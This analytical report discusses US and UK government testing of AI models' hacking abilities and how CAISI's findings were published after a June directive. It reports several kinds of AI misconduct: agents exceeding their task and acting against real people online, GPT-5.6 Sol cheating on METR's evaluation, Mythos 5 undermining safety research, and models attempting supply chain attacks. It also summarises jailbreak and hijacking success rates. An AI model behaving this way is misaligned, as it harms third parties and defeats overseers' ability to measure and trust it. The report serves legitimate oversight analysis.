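The Kimi K3 assessment was the quickest of the three. The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot made the model available. Moonshot planned to release the weights for download by 27 July. The institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2.

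Within days, Commerce Secretary Lutnick posted that "CAISI's latest report" showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and credited the country's innovators and technologists. He did much the same with the DeepSeek report in 2025. His post would be very odd if his department was supposed to be keeping all of CAISI's findings private that July.

GLM-5.3 was more worrying. Z.ai warned on 14 August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights were released, and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past the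 model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. A government assessment was particularly useful because Anthropic sells a competing product and said its own safeguarded models had resisted the same attacks.

The last two documents are guidance and contain no findings about any particular model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. It deals with control incidents, its term for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Its ten practices cover preparing technical controls, detecting and shutting down unwanted activity, and reporting. The ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly.

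CAISI wrote this guidance, under its new name, with two of the agencies that the executive order had put in charge of classified testing. The three agencies were evidently still working together in October, after the June order to stop publishing.

The draft on uplift must be later than the October guidance, because it appears above it on NIST's list. A report on managing AI incidents, which NIST announced on 2 November, doesn't belong in the table because it came from the agency's cybersecurity and privacy programme and summarised a workshop held on 14 May, before the directive, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

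### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The first report after the halt was also the broadest. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, so they didn't need Z.ai's permission or its online service. They used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check their setup, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They also used Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics questions, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower.

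They then compared GLM-5.2 with American and Chinese models on nine tests of ability. Five of them show the pattern:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
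| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code. In CTF-Archive, the model has to solve difficult puzzles from a university's security training platform. In PortBench, CAISI's private test, it has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

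The American models lead by a wide margin on the two hacking tests and on PortBench, but by very little on GPQA. Every model scored 95% or more on the three mathematics tests, which the table leaves out. Scores that high barely distinguish the models, so CAISI's ranking depends heavily on the harder tests.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. It rated the model's general ability on par with GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and its hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6, from February. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have trained for. DeepSeek's claim also looked weaker on a test it could not have trained for.

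The safety results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, picked the most effective for each situation, and never succeeded against the model. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for closed American models. The results gave businesses evidence that not every Chinese model shared the vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's agents in 2025. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, hacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures gave customers information that the company had not.

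GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. Its safeguards were apparently triggered by requests that sounded malicious, but not by the same kind of work presented as an ordinary technical job. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. These tests covered only what someone can get from the model by asking, not what they could get from a downloaded copy with its refusals removed.

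UK AISI reached a similar conclusion in its July analysis. It found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. This put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

Publication also let readers catch a small inconsistency. On 17 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same test. The gap is nearly three times that standard error, and neither document explains it. Different settings could account for it, and the ranking of the models doesn't change. Janet Egan had warned in June that secrecy would leave fewer people to notice discrepancies like this.

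### What 400 points means

CAISI's comparisons over time use the same scoring method as the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, but the GLM-5.2 report describes the scale with a different rule of thumb: 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty δ,

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

Raising a model's ability θ by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, therefore multiplies its odds by ten. CAISI stretched the scale so that this step measures 400 points. A gap of *D* points between two models then multiplies the odds by

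10^(D/400).

A 200-point gap corresponds to a factor of the square root of ten, or a little over three, which matches the tripling in the earlier report. Chess ratings use the same convention.

A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, but it usually multiplies the chance of solving it by much less. It would raise a 1% chance to about 9%, a 10% chance to about 53%, and an even chance to about 91%.

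GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the CTF-Archive puzzles (odds of about 2.4 to 1), and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% (about 0.65 to 1). If all the puzzles were equally hard, GPT-5.5's odds of solving one would be 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, a lead of about 227 points on CAISI's scale. The puzzles vary in difficulty, so the gap on that scale may differ. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its chart of general ability and made a separate calculation for hacking, so scores can't be compared between the two charts.

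The GLM-5.2 report has a page on this method and a paragraph on PortBench. NIST's list shows no separate paper on either, so CAISI seems to have only partly kept its promise in May to describe both more fully.

### American models as yardsticks

NIST lists no report after 9 June devoted to an American model, but the new reports do include American models and reveal more about them than the word "comparison" suggests.

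The GLM-5.2 report gives hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the model that had first alarmed officials. The report was publicly available on a government website five weeks after officials reportedly stopped CAISI publishing because of models like Mythos. Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of ExploitBench's milestones, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI tested both models, along with Opus 4.8, with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public can't use the models in that form, so Anthropic and OpenAI were almost certainly still cooperating with CAISI.

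The Kimi K3 assessment was more reserved. Its text compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The omission may reflect caution, or only that the document was shorter and two governments produced it in a week.

If the directive barred CAISI from publishing what American models can do, officials either made an exception for comparison scores or didn't enforce it. More likely, the directive was aimed at reports devoted to American models. The comparison scores are a poor substitute for those reports. The GLM-5.2 report gives one column of ability scores for Mythos Preview, while a report on Mythos Preview itself could have covered its skill in biology, how its safeguards held up and what Anthropic changed after the tests.

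### The missing tests for party narratives

For its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, as the president's AI Action Plan had called for.

The GLM-5.2 report has no such test. Its stated scope is "capabilities, security, and safeguards", and its appendix, which describes every benchmark, includes nothing on censorship or propaganda. The questions it calls sensitive are about biology. The appendix refers readers to the 2025 DeepSeek report for details of some older benchmarks, so CAISI reused parts of that work but not this test. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking, and the title of the GLM-5.3 assessment limits it to the same subject. Khanna's complaint in August was therefore correct about the two reports that had appeared by then.

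The security argument can't explain the omission. Knowing that a chatbot repeats Chinese Communist Party slogans doesn't help anyone attack a power station, and these findings would have embarrassed only Z.ai and the Chinese government. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for Kimi K3, since UK AISI and CAISI said that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to selected hacking tests. It is a weaker excuse for GLM-5.2, which CAISI hosted on its own servers and tested for about three weeks, on tasks ranging from olympiad science to hijacked calendar entries.

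So either CAISI didn't run the tests, or it ran them and left out the results. Not running them could have been a sensible decision by a small staff that thought hacking mattered more. Leaving out the results would mean that someone chose to withhold findings the president had asked for. The reports don't show which happened, and nothing in them connects the omission with the June directive.

### Whether CAISI had "stopped publishing its research"

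CAISI had published all three assessments and the incident guidance by 8 November, so the Associated Press's statement of that date is wrong if "research" includes model assessments, methods or guidance.

A later, narrower sentence in the same story refers to Congress asking why CAISI "suddenly stopped making public its reports about how safely certain AI systems were performing". If the "certain" systems are American, CAISI wasn't publishing such reports, but it hadn't published one for almost eighteen months before June, so they didn't stop suddenly that month. If the systems are Chinese, CAISI had assessed three of them since July.

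The story could also have been about a second pause, between 17 September and early December, when CAISI released no model assessments. But by 8 November that pause had lasted only seven weeks. CAISI had gone more than nine months without an assessment before its DeepSeek report of September 2025, and more than four months before its report on V4 Pro. Gaps of seven or even eleven weeks are ordinary for CAISI, so this one is not evidence of a new order.

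CAISI appears to have kept publishing reports on Chinese models while, as before, publishing no separate reports on American ones. It is less clear whether the directive ever interrupted the Chinese reports. CAISI published nothing about any model between 9 June and 17 July, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only on 16 June, and the report followed 31 days later. The GLM-5.3 report took 34 days, with no new halt reported. If officials held up the GLM-5.2 report, the delay was too short to show in this comparison. It would most likely have fallen in the nine days between 8 July, when CAISI finished its assessment, and 17 July, when it released the report. Even that is uncertain, because the report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day.

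The dates are also evidence against a pause on all publication while officials put the executive order into effect. CAISI published on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 before the order's deadline of 1 August, while that work was still going on. Either the directive never covered Chinese models, or someone made an exception for them within six weeks. The first possibility is simpler and would explain why Lutnick felt free to advertise the Kimi K3 result.

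No official seems to have announced that the halt had ended. Neither CAISI's release page for GLM-5.2 nor NIST's list mentions the halt. The White House had never confirmed the instruction, so it could let CAISI publish again without explaining what had changed or saying whether reports on American models were still forbidden.

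## Whether publishing results helps attackers, and whether other public tests fill the gap

In July CAISI published hacking scores on a public website for Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials in the spring. Nobody has shown that those scores helped an attacker. The danger of a published result depends on how specific it is and whether an attacker could have got the same information elsewhere, as attackers often could in 2026.

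### What an attacker can use

An overall score does little to help someone break into a computer. An attacker who reads that a model solves 57% of a set of hacking tasks still has to get hold of the model and make it work. Anyone with an account can also judge a public model by trying it.

Scores can affect how attackers spend their money, though. In April, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model got further through a simulated attack when it could use more tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and customers pay for. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relayed Drew Breunig's conclusion from this result that defenders need to spend more on finding flaws in their own systems than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Attackers could also take AISI's result as a reason to spend more.

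Comparisons between models are more sensitive, because thieves could use them to choose which model to steal and criminals could use them to choose which to rent. They are also the results that defenders and legislators most need. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can treat that gap as the time they have to fix their systems before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. The institute also calculated that a full run of one simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal could use those figures to choose a cheap tool, but the models' prices were already advertised.

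Disclosing a weakness in a model's safeguards is riskier, even in general terms. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the head of UK AISI's red team, Xander Davies, posted that his colleagues had jailbroken it within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies did not say how, but attackers learned that looking for a jailbreak was worth their time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his post was believed to be connected to the government's order against Anthropic a few days later. That link is unconfirmed, and other accounts trace the order to a jailbreak that Amazon had shown to officials.

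Attackers can immediately use only the working details of an attack, such as the text of a jailbreak or the code of an exploit. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 gave success rates for jailbreaks and hijacking methods, many of which were already public.

AI companies have drawn similar distinctions. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an *Issue Brief* on tests of biological risk. The brief recommends telling the public which model the evaluators tested, how it scored and how serious the risk is. Evaluators would share detailed threat scenarios and methods only with trusted experts. If they found a specific way to exploit a specific model, they would tell only the developer and others responsible for dealing with the risk until the developer had fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the public might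 learn only the overall level of risk.

The brief is preliminary and its advice depends on the results, but it allows some findings to be published about models that could help people make biological weapons. If the June directive covered every CAISI report, it was stricter than the developers' own association had thought necessary.

### What the Kimi K3 report gave away

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 23 July, is a good test of the argument that publishing results helps attackers. It contains scores, comparisons and a finding about safeguards, but no instructions an attacker could follow.

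One of the testers' two exercises was ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome that CAISI had also given GLM-5.2. Its most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in an average of 20.

The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. UK AISI built the exercise and had used it in April, so those earlier results can be compared with the joint ones.

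| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models, unnamed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |
| Mythos Preview (April test) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 (April test) | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

Kimi K3 got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. But Kimi K3 completed the attack once, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April.

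These samples are small. A model with a 7% chance of success on each ExploitBench task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty, assuming the tasks were equally hard and independent. For one complete attack in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from well under 1% to about 45%. The number of complete attacks is therefore not enough to tell Kimi K3 apart from the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April, although the average number of steps suggests that Mythos Preview was better.

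The exercises were also easier than real attacks in some ways. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in deliberately. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to work on, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws. The testers ran only a few exercises and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

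The report could help a criminal choose a tool, because it showed that a model due to become free to download could sometimes carry out such an attack, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. But Moonshot had put Kimi K3 online a week earlier, so the criminal could already have tried it. Defenders got the warning four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Once the weights were out, nobody could withdraw the model or repair downloaded copies, so keeping the finding secret until Moonshot had fixed the safeguards would have protected very little.

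A foreign intelligence service could learn that the best American models, with their system-level safeguards switched off, could fully exploit about half the flaws in the test. The institutes did not name those models, but they were not hard to guess. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Six days earlier, the highest score on the same test in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview, so the unnamed models were probably newer. The obvious candidates are Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI was testing that month.

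Leaving out the names may have spared the companies some publicity, but it didn't hide much from an attentive adversary. An adversary didn't need the names anyway, since the developers advertise which of their models are the most capable.

### What UK AISI publishes about American models

UK AISI names American models in its published results. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, AISI reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding from this that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The post ended by advising organisations to install security updates, restrict access and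 keep thorough logs.

Later results show how one published score can correct the impression left by another. UK AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the two models were comparable and that anyone could use OpenAI's.

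That impression did not last long. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of UK AISI's simulated attacks. In June the research group Epoch AI explained that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. Epoch AI could work this out because UK AISI had published results for both versions.

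UK AISI has also published findings that embarrassed American companies and the institute itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It admitted that it had deliberately left internet access open without monitoring designed to watch the agents in real time, and that it had set up some tasks incorrectly.

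Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the software platform where much of this happened, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It then named the models and described their behaviour. The security argument for withholding results supports something close to this, delaying disclosure while people repair the damage.

The British publications are a weaker substitute than they look, because UK AISI depends on American developers for access. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model on 1 September, the Financial Times reported, although comparable American organisations did get access. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, but one may have been the White House's request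 that American testers go first, which Politico reported in September. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week as Mythos 5.1.

The administration that told CAISI to stop publishing can also reduce what the British institute is able to publish, because export controls can cut off foreign testers' access to American models. June's export controls left users in allied countries without Anthropic's newest models until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a paper on the episode.

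### What developers disclose themselves

Developers' system cards contain far more about American models than CAISI ever published. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to 80 pages and covers hacking, biology, safeguards and the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. It has separate sections on findings from UK AISI and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, but none on findings from CAISI. Transformer noticed the same omission in this card and in Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable.

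UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. These jailbreaks work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI published these findings but left out details that might help attackers.

The cards don't mention CAISI, but it may have reported its findings privately or asked the companies not to mention them. Either way, an American reader could learn from OpenAI what British officials had found wrong with the model, but not what American officials had found.

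Developers also publish the kind of information a thief would most want. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI also reported a perfect score on ExploitBench. No account suggests that officials asked OpenAI to withhold either fact. Letting this score through would have been strange if they considered overall scores a serious danger, although they may have been unwilling to interfere with a company's announcement.

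The weakness of system cards is that the developer chooses the tests and writes up the results. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the earlier card for Mythos 5, because these depended on Anthropic's own tools or on very large computing budgets, as the Norwegian research centre Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found. (CAISS is a Norwegian centre with no connection to CAISI.)

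Simula also found that bad results were easy to miss. Anthropic's card included UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks, but put it under a reassuring headline. Simula saw similar problems in cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged Anthropic's more informative than theirs in some respects. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, also complained that OpenAI's cards omit much of what Anthropic's include. A buyer therefore can't directly compare two companies' cards.

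### What private evaluators can say

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than most outsiders could expect. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers.

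The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable, but it concluded from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research.

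OpenAI summarised METR's findings in its system card and linked to the full report. The summary mentions the cheating and METR's doubts but omits all three estimates. It also includes OpenAI's view that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. Readers of the full report could see that the measurement had settled little.

METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) wrote that it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

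Private evaluators publish biology test results too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results from tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had tested before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after the Journal's story, relied instead on public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, using scores from UK AISI's charts, developers' system cards, research papers and public leaderboards. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. None of the benchmark results in its appendix came from CAISI.

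The researchers also distinguished between exploiting known flaws and finding new ones, which a single score can combine. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but it was less clear whether it was much better at finding new ones. Companies using it had reported far more flaws, but this may have been because Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits to look for them.

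Epoch AI did not need any developer's approval for its conclusions. But it could analyse only what others had released, so it would have had much less material if UK AISI and the developers had also stopped publishing.

### If others already publish the figures

By mid-2026, much of what CAISI might have published about a released American model was available elsewhere. This weakens both the security case for the June directive and the critics' case against it, because foreign intelligence services and the public could all read the British reports and the system cards.

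An evaluation published by a tester that isn't selling the model helps a hospital or legislator much more than it helps an attacker. An attacker mainly wants to know what the model can do and can find out by trying it, while a hospital or legislator wants to know whether the developer's account is true and usually can't test it.

The strongest case that publishing results helps attackers involves restricted models, which attackers can't test themselves. When Anthropic first described Mythos Preview, sceptics suspected exaggeration, and a thief could have learned from a government score that the model was worth stealing. But UK AISI had already confirmed Anthropic's main claims in April, so stopping CAISI from publishing in June could not restore that doubt.

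The security argument for withholding results is stronger for findings that nobody else has disclosed, but it doesn't apply to ordinary scores for models already on sale.

### What only CAISI could add

CAISI could cover companies that the other public testers largely miss. On UK AISI's list of its blog posts, every 2026 post up to late October that names an American model in its title is about a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. CAISI has agreements with those two companies and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A series of reports with results from the same tests for all five companies' models would let buyers make comparisons that system cards don't allow.

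The agreements that NIST announced in May also allow classified testing, so CAISI could compare a model's abilities with what American intelligence agencies know about real attackers. Officials have the most reason to keep the findings from such comparisons secret, but they could still publish a general level of risk, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for biology.

Other public tests are least able to replace CAISI's reports as evidence about the government's own decisions. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models, and it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions. UK AISI or METR can tell the public how capable a model is, but neither can show what American officials knew when they restricted or approved it. A CAISI report, even one published months later with the sensitive parts removed, would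 let Congress and the public compare the decision with the evidence.

Pre-release reports on models would still miss some of the most serious problems. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a private research environment, before the government's voluntary window for checking a new model opened.

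## Who should test the models, and who can check the testers

UK AISI and private evaluators can test American models, but they can't supervise the American officials who do the same work. When those officials keep their results private, the public has to trust that the right agency ran the tests and that somebody checked its work. The executive order put the NSA, CISA and the Treasury in charge of testing models' hacking abilities and gave CAISI's parent agency a consulting role. The three lead agencies and CAISI all have serious weaknesses as testers.

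### Four agencies compared

| | NSA | CISA | Treasury | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Attacking and defending networks | Defending civilian networks | Threats to banks | Testing AI models, including for hacking and biology |
| Staff | Mostly spared from cuts, but lost leaders in 2025 | Down by a third | No known model-testing unit | Small but highly rated |
| Money | Classified budget | White House proposed a further $700 million cut | No known testing budget | About $15 million this year |
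| Developers' trust | Had access to Mythos by late April | Had no access to Mythos in late April | No known testing agreements | Agreements with five large developers |
| Threat to independence | Belongs to the Pentagon, which is in dispute with Anthropic | No Senate-confirmed leader | Its secretary lobbied over access to Anthropic's models | White House control over its leaders |

The NSA knows the most about hacking. According to the Brennan Center, it escaped steep cuts, although a political purge of its leadership in 2025 could make the new process harder to coordinate. Its lack of independence is a bigger problem. A federal judge found that the Pentagon, its parent department, had unconstitutionally abused its power by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it could have reasons to keep quiet about a software flaw that a model finds during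 a test. Nobody has shown that either conflict of interest affected a result.

CISA's mission suits the work, because it advises the utilities and hospitals that would have to repair the systems a model could attack. But in June the Brennan Center described the agency as "in tatters". The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The order doesn't say how CISA would find people to test models.

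The same analysis argues that the order relies on the Treasury to fill this gap in leadership, though the department's cybersecurity knowledge is mostly about banks. A defender of the arrangement could reply that the Treasury can borrow testers from other agencies, and that Bessent's influence with the president makes it more likely that someone will act on the results. But that influence also makes him less neutral. Transformer reported that in June, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models.

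CAISI is the only one of the four whose main job is evaluating AI models. It is also the only one with a public record of testing them for biological risks, which the order's process does not cover. Its agreements with five developers show that companies will share unreleased models with it, but they may find this easy because CAISI can't block a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is also in the Commerce Department and runs export controls, can do something close to that. It issued the June order against Anthropic, so a developer might now worry about where in the department CAISI's findings go. The reported trigger for that order, though, was a jailbreak that Amazon had found.

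Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Departments of Energy, War or State, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. They worried that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with testing for safety. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The June bill on CAISI's status would order a study of moving it out of NIST, but nobody expects a move soon.

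### Two budget figures and three heads

Press reports put CAISI's annual budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, and both figures are right. The higher one, from Transformer, includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

The two outlets also compared CAISI's budget with UK AISI's. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer put UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million. So UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year, and the ratios differ only because the outlets used different figures for CAISI. The proposed cut to CISA alone is more than 45 times CAISI's budget this year.

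CAISI also had three heads between April and the end of the summer. Accounts differ on who made the first change, from Collin Burns to Chris Fall, and on whether Burns had properly started the job. On 23 April Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but chose Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A Commerce official thanked Burns and gave no reason for the change. Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer.

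Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Since Fall resigned in July, Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been CAISI's acting director, so CAISI has no full-time leader to argue for its work.

### How little the tests counted in June

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the testing framework, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes on 12 June to comply with the export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The department had never before used that legal power to control access to an AI model.

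Transformer argued that CAISI's tests of Mythos had little influence, citing a Politico list of seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to the model. The list included Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick but nobody from CAISI. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but his technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials were held the following Monday.

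This is fairly good evidence that CAISI didn't make the decision, but weaker evidence that its findings were ignored. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, could have read CAISI's results and acted on them without inviting Fall to the meeting. Transformer gives less evidence about the delay to GPT-5.6. It doesn't report what CAISI found or whether anyone disagreed with it.

The order's classified testing process could not have guided the June decision either, because it was only ten days old. The Brennan Center took the episode as a warning that officials might act before finishing their own tests. It also asked what would happen if the 30 days of government access ran out while testers and a developer still disagreed about a flaw. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company could go ahead, but what happened to Anthropic might deter it.

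CAISI may have gained influence since then. By October it had a role in the testing framework, according to Reuters. The public can't tell how large that role is because the administration has kept the framework secret.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The executive order classified the tests of hacking ability but not the framework, which sets the terms for developers to take part. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that policymakers and others had therefore expected to see the framework.

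On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Nvidia staff attended the next day's briefing for companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order doesn't require officials to publish the framework.

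Officials also told the companies that they planned a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). If firms left out of the briefing decline to take part, as some in the industry feared, secrecy will also weaken a voluntary system in practice.

Five Democratic senators had already written to the administration on 3 August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Mark Warner's office, says they wanted answers about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) was addressed to six officials, including Bessent, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, but not to the director of the NSA or the head of CISA, whose agencies run two-thirds of the classified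 process.

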